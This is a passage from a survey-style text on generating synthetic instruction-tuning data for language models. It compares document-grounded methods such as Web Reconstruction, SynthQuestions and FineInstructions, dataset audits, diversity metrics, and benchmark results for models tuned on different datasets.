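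This filter removes answers that bring in a lot of outside material, but it cannot remove an answer that misstates the page using the page's own words. In the seed library example, the answer "Squash crosses with neighbouring plants, so seed saved from it rarely produces the same variety" has 15 distinct words, nine of which occur in the library's rules, for an overlap of 0.6. The answer "Squash rarely crosses with neighbouring plants, so its saved seed grows true" has an overlap of 1.0, although it contradicts the rules.

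### The page as text to rewrite

Jiang and colleagues designed Web Reconstruction to handle messy web pages. It needs no seed examples and uses an ordinary aligned model for every step. The model first writes a profile of the page's likely author, in 30 words or fewer, and then uses it to write a request. Two-thirds of the pages go through a branch called "web as instruction" and the rest through one called "web as response".

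In the first branch, the model writes a request to rework the page, with constraints on things like length, style or format. Half of the time, the request concerns only one part of the page. The request and the page together form the dataset's instruction, and the model's rewritten text is the answer. For the seed library, the instruction might be "Turn these rules into a three-line notice for new members", followed by the rules. The student has the page in its prompt during training, so it practises summarising, selecting and reformatting, with little need to memorise facts from the page.

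The second branch begins like backtranslation: the model writes a request that the page, or a part of it, would answer well. The model then drafts an answer without the page, and improves the draft after receiving the page. The revised draft, rather than the page, becomes the answer in the finished pair. Jiang and colleagues explain that the draft gives the answer a natural, fluent style and that the revision adds the page's information.

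This procedure makes it unclear whether a statement in the answer came from the page or from the model. The revision prompt contains an instruction to write a factually correct answer based on the page, but none to delete statements the page doesn't support, and no later step checks for them. An answer about saving seed could combine the library's rule on squash with a false claim about tomatoes that came from the model, and the student would learn both.

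The researchers drew 70% of their pages from the general web, 15% from mathematical pages and 15% from code. They made two versions of the dataset, each with 100,000 pairs, using Llama-3-70B-Instruct for one and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for the other. They estimate that the GPT-4o-mini version cost $38.57 at OpenAI's discounted rate for batch jobs, or about 39 cents per 1,000 pairs. That is within Magpie's price range, so processing a page for every pair need not make generation expensive, at least when somebody else has already collected the pages. The "web as response" pairs cost about twice as much as the others because the model answers twice.

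### A question from the page, an answer from the model

A document can also be used to generate only the request. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a real request comes from a situation in which someone with a particular job or interest has read something and wants help for a reason. They trace real requests back to such situations, then use the results as examples for inventing new ones. Their dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million requests.

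The process started with 1.92 million conversations from seven public datasets. Removing noise and near-duplicates left 690,000. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored the opening request of each conversation against seven criteria adapted from Arena-Hard, such as specificity and technical accuracy, and 29,000 requests met all seven. For each of these requests, the model picked out the key concepts, and a Google search for them was used to find the top page. The model then described a person who might have read that page and then sent the request.

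In the second stage, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, receives a new web page and some of the examples. It invents a user and a motive, then writes the request this user would send.

One source page in Zhu and colleagues' paper is a scientific abstract about thyroid cancer. It describes using multiplex PCR, a technique for copying several stretches of DNA at once, to find mutations in cells drawn from a thyroid lump with a fine needle. According to the abstract, more than 20% of people have a lump that a doctor can feel, and 95% of lumps are harmless. From this page, the model generated a scenario in which a medical researcher is developing a diagnostic tool, has read about the limits of current tests and has some needle samples. The researcher asks how to design a tool that uses multiplex PCR to detect several mutations together and addresses a weakness of the standard needle test,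 which often misses cancer when used to distinguish malignant from benign growths of one type.

A model asked only for a medical question would probably not have written this one. The question is grounded, meaning that its subject and details come from a document. A grounded answer would also take its content from the document, for example by naming the mutations that the study looked for or reporting how many cancers the method found. Zhu and colleagues don't mention showing the abstract to the model that writes the answer, or checking the answer against the abstract afterwards. Going by their description, the answer depends on what the model learned about thyroid genetics in training.

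This matters more for SynthQuestions than for a set of easy questions, since models are more likely to make mistakes on specialised subjects. Zhu and colleagues state that they have not assessed the dataset for hallucination, meaning false statements in fluent text, and that it may lead models to produce false or unfaithful content. Its answers are closer in accuracy to Magpie's than to DoG-Instruct's, even though every request was generated from a page.

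The filter scores only the requests, using the same seven criteria listed in the generator's prompt, and discards any that score below 3. Unsurprisingly, since the generator was given these criteria, fewer than 1% of the requests score that low, and 45% get full marks. Most of the selection happens afterwards, when the researchers group the requests by topic and keep the highest-scoring ones in each group.

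### FineInstructions: real questions matched to pages

In all the methods so far except WebInstruct, a model generates questions that someone might ask about a page. Patel and colleagues instead start with questions that people have asked, then look for pages that answer them. They want enough pairs to replace ordinary web text in pretraining, a more ambitious goal than instruction tuning, so *FineInstructions* contains more than a billion pairs. Producing that many with a large model would be too expensive, so Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produces examples for each stage, and smaller models trained on those examples do most of the processing.

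The first stage turns questions into templates. The researchers gathered about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources, including chatbot logs, search engines and forums, and removed harmful queries and those that overlapped with common benchmarks. A model with 1 billion parameters then replaced the specific parts of each query with labelled gaps. One template is "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" For each of the roughly 18 million templates, the model also described the kind of document that could fill the gaps and answer the question.

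The second stage matches pages with templates. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Patel and colleagues trained such a model to place a page close to the document descriptions of templates that it can answer. A single list would blend the different subjects of a long page, so they compute six. One is an average over the whole page. Each of the other five concentrates on one region, and in the *k*th of them the token at position *t* has a weight proportional to

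exp(−½ ((*t* − *c*ₖ) / 0.05*T*)²), with *c*ₖ = *kT*/6,

where *T* is the page's length in tokens. On a page of 600 tokens, the five regions have their centres at tokens 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and the weight drops to 61% of its peak 30 tokens from the centre. This seems to work as intended, because the position of the region that retrieved a template correlates almost perfectly (0.99) with the position of the answer on the page. A template counts as a match if its similarity to the page is above 0.865, a threshold the researchers picked by hand. They then sample six templates per page, so that the mix of simple and complex ones resembles real chatbot queries.

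In the third stage, a model with 3 billion parameters fills the gaps and selects the passage that answers the question. It may add an opening phrase or reword slightly, but at least 80% of the answer must be copied from the page. To copy an excerpt, the model writes only the first and last few words, and a program pastes in everything between them. This saves computation and prevents the model from introducing an error in the middle of a quotation. In about 5% of the model's training examples, the template doesn't fit the page and the output is empty.

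Finally, a judge model with 3.8 billion parameters rates how well each answer addresses the question, and the pipeline drops answers with low ratings. Patel and colleagues report that the judge also removes badly filled templates and answers that do not come from the page.

One printed example comes from a mailing list for people with insulin pumps, where members were arguing about how often to floss. The pipeline matched the post with the template about medical conditions and produced the question "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer mentions severe gum disease and a dry mouth, and reproduces the original author's misspellings. It matches the post, but anyone who asked that question would expect to hear about the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A real question and a real passage can still make a weak pair when the question is much broader than the passage.

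Patel and colleagues also measured how evenly the pipeline uses its templates. It produced about 1.08 billion instructions from one large web corpus, using 4.3 million templates. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, and most produced fewer than 1,000 each. They therefore call the data highly diverse.

The figures rule out the worst kind of repetition, but variety is still limited. A template with a share of 0.09% would have produced almost a million instructions, and about three-quarters of the templates were never used. The number in use grows with the number of documents raised to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents would bring in only about 1.7 times as many templates. Starting with real queries also does not preserve the mix of things people ask, because the queries that get used depend on the web pages. GooAQ, a collection of questions, supplied roughly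 14% of the original queries but accounts for about half of the instructions. StackExchange supplied almost half of the queries but accounts for no more than 1% of the instructions, perhaps because few ordinary web pages can answer the technical questions people post there.

### The case for documents

Advocates of generating data from documents mainly cite accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that text written by people contains fewer false statements than text a model writes from memory, so answers based on it should also contain fewer. Patel and colleagues add that training on a generator's output can amplify the generator's errors and biases. The generator has little opportunity to introduce these when most of the answer is a near-exact excerpt. How far this argument applies to a dataset depends on what keeps its answers close to the source text.

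| Dataset | Pairs | What the page supplies | What ties the answer to the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback, strictest selection | 41,821 | The answer | The answer is the page's own text |
| WebInstruct | 10 million | Question and answer | Extraction from the page, followed by refinement |
| DoG-Instruct | 12,426 | Instruction and answer, lightly rewritten | A filter on shared words |
| Web Reconstruction | 100,000 | Text to rewrite, or material for revising a draft | The page is in the generator's prompt, with no later check |
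| SynthQuestions | 1 million | The request | No described step |
| FineInstructions | About 1.08 billion | Details of the request, and the answer | Copied text makes up at least 80%, and a judge model rates the result |

A second argument, from Patel and colleagues, is that a student trained on another model's answers learns mainly to imitate that model's style, while excerpts from documents could teach it facts, including ones that the generator does not know. Li and colleagues object to distillation because it requires an existing strong model and does not show how to build one. Backtranslation needs only a base model, some seed pairs and the web.

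The third advantage of using web documents is their variety, since people have written about nearly everything that interests them. Zhu and colleagues add that language makes sense only within a situation, so requests based on a page, a person and a motive should resemble real ones more closely than requests that a model writes from other requests. They report that student models trained without this grounding were weaker. Documents also make it easy to change the subject matter. Jiang and colleagues get more medical data from Web Reconstruction by giving it more medical pages.

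Finally, Chen and colleagues argue that their method has no theoretical limit on the amount of data as long as new text keeps arriving. This is true of the number of pairs, but the slow growth in *FineInstructions*' templates suggests that the variety of tasks increases much more slowly.

### What documents cost

Much of the text on the web is unsuitable for instruction data. Humpback's strictest filter rejected about 92% of the segments, even though simpler rules had already removed adverts and menus. Rejected segments still cost money, because a model has to write an instruction for each one and then rate the result.

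Cleaner pages would solve only part of the problem, because few authors were writing an answer to a request. Humpback's backward model was given a page describing a company's sports coaching for individual clients, and it wrote a request in which the company's owner asks what to include in materials for parents. The page is an example of such materials, but it gives the owner no advice. DoG-Instruct and Web Reconstruction rewrite pages to correct the tone and remove irrelevant sentences, but the more a model rewrites, the less evidence the page provides that the answer is correct. A copied answer stays faithful to the page but may not suit the request, as the flossing post shows.

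Other questions make sense only next to their page. The SynthQuestions prompt requires generated requests to be self-contained and to quote whatever they need from the page, but not all of them do. One page advertises a home-care company in Connecticut, and its text stops just before the list of what the basic cleaning package includes. The request generated from it asks for a customised version of this package, with an analysis of its costs and benefits. A model that answers without the page has to make up the services and prices, and even the page would not help much. Some earlier datasets, including the one with the question about Helen's club, avoid the problem by placing the questions after the document, as in a reading test. Training on them teaches a student model to answer questions about a passage it is given, rather than to answer on its own.

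The corpus also limits which tasks the data can cover. Humpback did badly on requests for unusual formats, such as a picture of a cat made from keyboard characters or a sentence in which every word begins with Y. Li and colleagues propose using more pages or favouring rare kinds of text, but few pages of any kind contain these formats. In *FineInstructions*, templates for complicated requests have many gaps, which makes them hard to match with a page and hard to fill, because one document must supply all the details. Li and colleagues also warn that a model trained on web text could amplify the biases in that text.

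Licensing is harder to assess. A method that copies passages into its answers also redistributes them, which presumably creates more legal exposure than using a page as a source of ideas. Datasets of human requests also have their own licence terms. Zhu and colleagues list the licence of LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the seven datasets that supplied their seed requests, as unknown, and another dataset in their study permits only non-commercial use. Data generated from documents is therefore subject to the rights of authors and websites as well as the generator's restrictions.

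## What inspection of the datasets shows about variety, detail and errors

Some of the claims for each approach are about the data itself, such as that documents keep answers accurate or that an aligned model generates varied questions without guidance. Researchers can check these claims before training a model by reading a sample of the pairs or computing statistics over thousands of them. However, people have read only small samples, and several of the studies come from researchers who built one of the datasets being compared.

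### Errors in the answers

Wang and colleagues audited Self-Instruct by drawing 200 instructions at random, each with one instance, and having one of their own team judge every part. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of the examples, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was a correct and acceptable response in 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%. Of the 92 examples with some fault, 84 had a bad output, so GPT-3 wrote usable tasks far more often than usable answers. Sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way on the 54%, and because only one person judged the examples, we don't know how often a second would have agreed.

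Wang and colleagues note that most of the generated examples, even those with errors, have the right format or are partly correct, and argue that they can still guide training. This fits the earlier finding that a base model tuned only on poems starts to answer ordinary requests. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *CoachLM*, argue instead that low-quality pairs make it harder for a model to connect its knowledge with a user's request. Errors can be counted by inspecting the data, but finding out which ones do harm requires training a model on it.

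*CoachLM* describes a much larger audit, this one of Alpaca, which was generated with a newer model than the GPT-3 used for Self-Instruct. Seventeen language experts and their reviewers spent 129 working days on about 6,000 examples. They first set aside 1,088, mostly as unsuitable for revision. About 450 of these lacked a key part. For instance, the instruction in one was to write a creative title for "this article", but the input was only a placeholder for a link. The experts then revised 2,301 (46.8%) of the remaining examples.

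The 46.8% includes answers that were correct but fell short in other ways. The experts had to improve a faulty pair until it scored at least 95 out of 100 on criteria that included warmth, richness and layout. In 43.7% of the revised answers, the main change was to add explanation, background or another angle. Another 24.5% mainly needed rewriting for fluency, relevance or logic, and 23.3% needed a better layout or tone. Only 6.7% mainly needed a correction of fact, calculation or common sense. That is about 154 answers, or 3% of the pairs reviewed.

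The true rate of factual error is probably higher than 3%. The paper counts each answer once, under its main revision, so the 6.7% does not include false statements that an expert removed during a general rewrite. The experts also set aside about 300 pairs as too specialised for them, and false answers are likely to be more common among those.

*Donkii* (2023) uses a narrower definition of an error. Three of its authors compared 300 Alpaca examples with their closest matches in a version that volunteers had corrected, without knowing which was which. They labelled one example in a pair as faulty only if all three agreed that it contained an error that made the other clearly better. An answer that was only short or cold would not count as faulty. Because audits define errors so differently, their error rates are little help in judging which dataset is better.

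Chen and colleagues used the same criteria to assess several datasets. An annotator took 50 random examples from each, checked the claims with a search engine, and recorded whether the answer followed the instruction, whether it contained a factual error, and whether the text was fluent. The table doesn't include their wrapper's training examples.

| Dataset | Where the answers come from | Follows the instruction | Contains a factual error | Fluent |
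|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 94% | 22% | 92% |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| LongForm | Human-written text | 76% | 14% | 84% |
| Humpback (unofficial copy) | Web text | 48% | 12% | 62% |
| DoG-Instruct | Human-written text, lightly rewritten by a Llama 2 model | 96% | 12% | 96% |

All three document-based datasets have fewer factual errors than the two fully synthetic ones, even though much stronger models generated the fully synthetic data. But Alpaca-GPT-4 and DoG-Instruct differ by only five examples. Combined, the fully synthetic datasets have 20 errors in 100 answers and the document-based ones have 19 in 150, a difference that chance could easily produce. The whole check took about eight hours for 300 examples, or a little over a minute and a half each, which is not long to search for evidence on an answer of several hundred words. Errors that took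 effort to find probably went unrecorded in every dataset.

Humpback's answers are unchanged web text, so its 12% error rate comes from the people who wrote the pages. Using documents can therefore bring the error rate no lower than that of the documents themselves. Copying also produces many answers that don't follow their instructions. Fewer than half of Humpback's do, which is close to what the Humpback researchers' own hand labels implied.

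Chen and colleagues also audited the examples used to train their wrapper and found a factual error in ten of the 50. The lower figure for the finished dataset (six in 50) is consistent with their assumption that such errors would not carry over.

None of this measures whether an answer is faithful to the page it was generated from. The annotator checked answers against search results, so an answer that repeats a page's mistake counts as an error, while one that adds a true fact the generator learned in training passes. The difference between faithfulness and accuracy matters most when the page contains information that a search won't find, such as one seed library's return date.

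Answers that a model writes in its own words can be more complete and fluent than extracts from a document without being more accurate. In *SELF-FOVEATE*, Li, Lu and Zhao (2025) generated questions from Wikipedia passages and compared answers copied from the passage with answers the model wrote from it. GPT-4o rated 76.6% of the written answers as highly complete, compared with 36.7% of the copied ones, and 93.0% as highly fluent, compared with 64.9%. A copied phrase like "QuantumX processor" may be correct, but a model trained on such answers would learn to reply in fragments.

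### Measuring variety

Researchers can find errors by reading a sample of a dataset, but not repetition, because a near-copy of any given instruction is unlikely to be in the same sample. They therefore measure variety over thousands of instructions, using metrics that capture different aspects of it.

Verb-noun counts show what kinds of task a dataset contains. A parser, a program that analyzes grammar, finds each instruction's main verb and its direct object, so "Write a short essay about school safety" becomes "write, essay". Wang and colleagues found such a pair in 26,559 of their 52,445 instructions. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, cover 14% of the dataset, or about 28% of the instructions that have a pair, so a few task types do not dominate the dataset. But the method ignores the subject, so an essay on school safety and an essay on tax law count as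 the same task, while "compose an essay" counts as a new one. Xu and colleagues include a similar chart for Magpie, as do Chen and colleagues for DoG-Instruct, but these charts do not provide a score for ranking datasets.

A second measure is overlap with the seeds. Wang and colleagues compared each generated instruction with all 175 seeds and recorded the highest ROUGE-L score. They report that a "decent number" of instructions had little overlap, so GPT-3 was not just copying. But ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so it can miss instructions that follow a seed's format in different words. Xu and colleagues reran Self-Instruct with Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce 100,000 examples, and found that the format of the instructions mostly stayed within the patterns of the seeds. They give no figure for this. The same model had produced varied instructions for Magpie, so the seeds are a more likely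 cause than the model.

The remaining measures compare instructions by their embeddings instead of their wording. For Magpie, Xu and colleagues computed the distance from each instruction to its nearest neighbour, then used these distances to remove repeats and their average to compare generator settings. More random sampling moved the instructions further apart and made them harder, but slightly lowered their quality, so a dataset's variety depends partly on the settings its designer chose. The average distance is only comparable between samples of the same size, because neighbours get closer as a dataset grows.

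A t-SNE map plots embeddings as dots in two dimensions, keeping similar instructions near each other. Xu and colleagues mapped 10,000 instructions from each of four datasets and found that those from Magpie's larger model covered the whole area occupied by Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, another collection of model-written conversations. In maps by Zhu and colleagues, SynthQuestions covered more area than any of seven other synthetic datasets, including those three. Such maps are a weak basis for ranking datasets, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances, and a few odd instructions can enlarge a dataset's area even if most of its dots are clustered together.

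The Vendi score gives a number instead of a picture. Roughly, it is the number of distinct items in a collection, with near-copies counting as a fraction of an item. For *n* instructions, let *K* be the table of similarities between every pair, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

For example, a dataset might contain the instructions "Explain how a seed library works", "Describe how a seed library operates" and "Write a haiku about rain". If the first two have a similarity of 0.8 and the third is unrelated to both, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07, and the score is 2.35. The score would be 1.89 if the first two were identical, and 3 if all three were unrelated.

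Replacing the second instruction with a line of gibberish would also raise the score to about 3, because the formula counts any kind of difference. Nor does a high score show that the student model would learn anything from the data, since thousands of unrelated questions it can already answer would score very high.

On samples of 10,000 instructions, SynthQuestions has the highest Vendi score of the synthetic datasets that Zhu and colleagues compared. It also has the highest MTLD of these datasets, a measure of vocabulary based on how long a text runs before its words start to repeat. It scores 77.2, against 73.9 for UltraChat and 64.1 for Alpaca. MAmmoTH2's data also comes from web pages but has the lowest score in the comparison, 53.0, so documents do not guarantee a rich vocabulary. Human data varies even more, from 58.4 for conversations collected by Chatbot Arena to 86.6 for WildChat,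 a collection of real chatbot logs.

Zhu and colleagues did not include Magpie in any of these comparisons, and Xu and colleagues compared Magpie's coverage only with datasets from 2023. Both datasets look more varied than Alpaca, but these measurements don't show which of the two is more varied.

### Dull questions from rich pages

Even when a document supplies the subject, the model still has to generate the questions. According to Li, Lu and Zhao, a model that writes questions about a passage in a single step produces simple, monotonous ones. They cover the most prominent facts and miss minor details, links between distant sentences and the meaning of metaphors. Their method, Self-Foveate, has the model extract these missed elements first and then write a question from each.

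They compared it with three earlier ways of generating questions from the same Wikipedia passages, using two measures of variety. The first is based on Self-BLEU, which counts the sequences of two to five words that each question shares with the others. The second is the distance between the questions' embeddings. A higher score on either measure means more variety.

| Passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
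|---|---|---|
| Self-QA (one-step questions) | 0.593 | 0.838 |
| Bonito (a specialised 7-billion-parameter model) | 0.494 | 0.838 |
| Wiki2023 | 0.550 | 0.842 |
| Self-Foveate | 0.665 | 0.851 |
| Questions by crowd workers | 0.695 | 0.840 |

The scores for meaning hardly differ, presumably because the passages largely determine what the questions are about, but the scores for wording differ a lot. Grounding a dataset in documents seems to give it varied subjects but not necessarily varied tasks, and a designer who checks only embeddings could miss a lack of variety in the tasks.

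Crowd workers used the most varied wording on SQuAD and on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one article. On FilmWiki, a set of passages about films, the reference questions were written by a language model and score only 0.316 for variety of wording, below the one-step method (0.406) and Self-Foveate (0.563). Matching the variety of the test questions is therefore a much lower standard on FilmWiki than on the other two datasets.

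GPT-4o also judged Self-Foveate's questions to be harder. Given anonymous sets of questions about the same passage, it chose Self-Foveate's set as more difficult than the one-step method's 71% of the time on SQuAD, 90% on HotpotQA and 85% on FilmWiki. Part of the difficulty may be accidental, since Li, Lu and Zhao found that some of their questions had no answer in the passage. They added a step that rewrites these questions over several rounds, but warn that such checks cannot remove every invented detail.

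### Repetition in aligned models

Without documents, the data depends more on the generator's own tendencies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, 81% of the pairs of responses to the same request had an embedding similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8. Different models also gave very similar responses, sometimes with long stretches of identical text. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two main clusters.

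These figures are less alarming than they look, because all the responses answered the same request and should resemble each other to some extent. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that a similarity threshold can't be interpreted without a baseline. The earlier study compared responses to the same request with responses to different requests, which are naturally less alike, and did not measure how similar 50 people's answers to the same request would be.

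*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. All the models overused a small set of words, such as "light", and certain opening phrases and rhymes. Which ones they overused depended on the model's family, its size and the prompt. Every model also had a "long tail" of abilities that it seldom used. If the same is true of writing instructions, changing the prompt or mixing models from different families should recover some of the missing variety. This would help explain why designers use personas, topics and source pages.

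None of the three studies examined instruction data, so we can only assume that their findings apply to it. Magpie is the closest match, because it gives a model the same short prompt millions of times. Alpaca and Self-Instruct vary the examples in the prompt, and a document-based method changes most of the prompt every time. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that rigid formatting templates reduce variety, which is a concern for Magpie because its whole prompt is part of a template. It also cites work in which aligned models did worse than base models on tasks that call for unpredictable output, and a more recent finding that preference-tuned models can do better than base models when quality is also considered. A base model's more varied output may therefore include a lot of text that is not worth training on.

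### Specificity and difficulty

An instruction is specific if it names particular things, constrains the answer or describes a situation the answer must fit. "Write a notice for a library" does hardly any of this, while "I run a seed library in a village hall; write a 60-word notice asking members to return bean seed by 30 November" does all three. Specificity differs from difficulty, since the seed library notice is easy to write, while "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" has little detail and is extremely hard.

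The available scores blur this distinction. Zhu and colleagues report total scores on a seven-point scale, where specificity counts for only one point. They count an instruction as specific if it asks for a specific output, so a bare arithmetic question could earn that point without mentioning any situation. In samples of 10,000 unfiltered instructions per dataset, scores for SynthQuestions clustered nearer the top of the scale than those for other recent synthetic datasets.

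In the full unfiltered set, 84% of the generated requests scored 6 or 7. Full marks were about ten times as common as among the human requests that the researchers scored the same way. The generated requests are much more demanding than those people typically send, partly by design. Whether this is a strength depends on what the student model is for, since people often send short, vague requests and SynthQuestions contains few of them. The scale comes from Arena-Hard, so the dataset also inherently resembles that benchmark.

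The revisions that Liu and colleagues' language experts made to 1,079 Alpaca instructions give some idea of how often vagueness was a problem. About a quarter of these instructions mainly needed rewriting because they were confusing, ambiguous or impossible to carry out. Only 7% mainly needed more context, requirements or examples, and most of the others needed better grammar or layout. The experts seem to have left many clear but generic instructions unrevised.

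Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rate Magpie's instructions for difficulty and for quality, which they define as clarity, specificity and coherence. Most instructions rated average or better for quality. Those generated by the 70-billion-parameter model were rated higher for quality than the smaller model's but had a similar spread of difficulty. Because a model may give higher ratings to text from its own family, Xu and colleagues also had Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, from a different developer, rate the smaller model's instructions. Its scores were even higher, which makes simple favouritism unlikely but also shows that ratings depend on the model that gives them.

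Instructions can be difficult without being generated from documents. GPT-4o rated the instructions that PiKa generated from personas far harder than Magpie's. Using documents does not ensure difficulty, as the one-step questions about Wikipedia show. In both approaches, difficulty seems to come from asking for it or planning the question before writing it.

Researchers now use ratings of this kind to compare collections that mix many sources. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used Magpie's labelling prompts, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge, to tag every example in two large public collections, Tulu and SmolTalk, for task type, difficulty, quality and safety. Because the judge's output was irregular, the researchers had to add worked examples to the prompts and use a program that tolerates malformed labels. The two collections' ratings can be compared with each other because the same model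 judged both, but not with ratings of other datasets by other judges.

### Skewed labels, unsafe content and test questions

Wang and colleagues see GPT-3's unbalanced labels in classification tasks as a sign of the model's existing biases, and worry that feeding a model's output back into its prompts could also amplify stereotypes about gender or race. Their 200-example audit could not have detected unbalanced labels, because each example may be valid on its own even if 95% of the sentences in a grammar task are grammatically correct. Finding the imbalance requires counting labels across a whole task.

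Safety checks use classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. Xu and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 2 and flagged less than 1% of each Magpie dataset. Zhu and colleagues used a later version, Llama Guard 3, and flagged 4.32% of SynthQuestions. Most of the difference comes from one category, specialised advice, which covers financial, medical and legal matters. It accounts for 3.60% of SynthQuestions, compared with 0.64% of the data from Magpie's smaller model and 0.45% of the data from the larger one.

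Without that category, the totals are roughly 0.7% for SynthQuestions and 0.2% for Magpie. About a third of the 0.7% concerns defamation and elections, which Xu and colleagues do not list as categories. The two detectors may also differ in what they flag within the categories they share, so the figures do not show that documents make data more dangerous. A plausible explanation is that web pages lead the generator to medical and legal subjects more often, as the thyroid abstract did. Zhu and colleagues do not consider these examples harmful in themselves, but think their answers should be read with care. They planned to remove potentially harmful content before release.

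Human reviewers may object to more than a classifier does. The experts who reviewed Alpaca excluded about 170 of their 6,000 examples, or nearly 3%, as toxic, sensitive or under copyright. This figure is also not comparable with the others, because it includes copyright exclusions.

If a dataset contains benchmark questions, a student model trained on it can score well by memorizing the answers. Zhu and colleagues removed human requests that resembled prompts in AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard before using the rest as examples for the generator. This protects the seed examples from contamination, but the web pages added later could also contain test questions, particularly pages about mathematics, where exercises circulate widely.

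Instruction data generated without documents can still contain test tasks, because the generator may have memorised them. For Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues wrote their seed tasks without consulting existing datasets and generated the data with a GPT-3 model that had no instruction tuning. They excluded OpenAI's newer models from one comparison because those models had probably been trained on the test set, Super-Natural Instructions. Alpaca and other later datasets used such models as generators. Any test tasks these models had memorised could reappear in the data in different words, and a check for matching text would miss them.

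## Comparisons of models trained on whole datasets

Faulty or repetitive pairs matter only if they make the trained model worse. To check this, researchers tune copies of one base model on different datasets and test each copy. The datasets usually differ in several ways at once, such as their size, the model that wrote the answers and the length of those answers, so these studies can show which dataset worked better but rarely why. The tuned models were GPT-3 and small open models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are useful for comparing the datasets but not for judging what models can do now.

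### Self-Instruct against human-built datasets

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared Self-Instruct with two hand-built collections, the T0 training data and Super-Natural Instructions. They tuned GPT-3 on each of the three datasets, taking 50,000 examples from each hand-built collection to keep the sizes similar. The 119 test tasks came from the part of Super-Natural Instructions outside its training set.

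| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-Natural Instructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct and Super-Natural Instructions | 51.6 |

GPT-3 learned less about doing tasks than the jump from 6.8 to 39.9 suggests. An untuned T5 model with a sixteenth as many parameters scored 25.7. Untuned GPT-3 tended to keep writing long after it should have stopped, which lowers ROUGE-L, so part of the gain probably came from learning to stop. The two-point lead over the T0 data is more informative, and suggests that GPT-3's own output was about as useful as a large human-built collection when neither came from the benchmark. GPT-3 scored about ten points higher when trained on the benchmark's own training set, which Wang and colleagues attribute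 to that set's similarity to the test tasks in style and format.

That advantage disappeared on ordinary requests. Some of the researchers wrote 252 new tasks in areas such as email, social media and entertainment, then graded each model's answers from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid). GPT-3 tuned on its own data did much better than GPT-3 tuned on either human-built collection. If A and B both count as acceptable, it was only five percentage points behind InstructGPT. The graders had also developed the method, and their agreement with each other was moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even so, the training data that produced the best results on one test produced clearly worse results than its rival on the other, so a dataset's rank depends heavily on how closely the test resembles it.

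On the 252 tasks, the gains from adding data almost stopped at around 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the dataset, and on the research tasks they levelled off after a few hundred. Rewriting the dataset's answers with a better model improved the result further, so the quality of the answers was one limit.

### Two synthetic datasets, thirteen points apart

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran a larger comparison to test Magpie. They tuned Llama-3-8B on each of the datasets below, then measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Magpie-Air is the data from the 8-billion-parameter generator, and Magpie-Pro is from the 70-billion-parameter one.

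| Dataset | Examples | Who wrote the requests | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, rerun with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | Model | 7.2 | 4.0 | – |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | Model | 8.3 | 3.6 | 50.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | Model | 8.5 | 5.1 | 42.9 |
| GenQA | 6.47 million | Model | 9.1 | 3.0 | 43.1 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | People | 9.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 |
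| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | Mixed sources | 12.9 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | People | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 |
| Magpie-Air, unfiltered | 300,000 | Model | 22.0 | 15.8 | – |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | Model | 22.7 | 14.9 | 52.2 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | Model | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Over 10 million | Unpublished | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

Fully synthetic datasets had both the lowest and the highest win rates among the public datasets. Since the datasets differ in size, Xu and colleagues also tuned the model on the first 100,000 examples of Magpie-Air, which match the Self-Instruct rerun in size and generator. The win rate was 20.2%, against 7.2% for Self-Instruct. Neither dataset used source documents, so the choice of fully synthetic method alone can change the win rate by 13 points.

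Xu and colleagues blame the narrow range of Self-Instruct's instructions, but the answers may matter just as much. Self-Instruct's original answers were very short, while Magpie's examples are several hundred tokens long. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instructions' variety from that of the answers' style.

Dataset size had much less effect than the method. GenQA is the largest public dataset in the table and has one of the lowest scores. Training on 3 million Magpie-Air examples instead of 100,000 raised the win rate from 20.2% to 23.0%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points for each figure.

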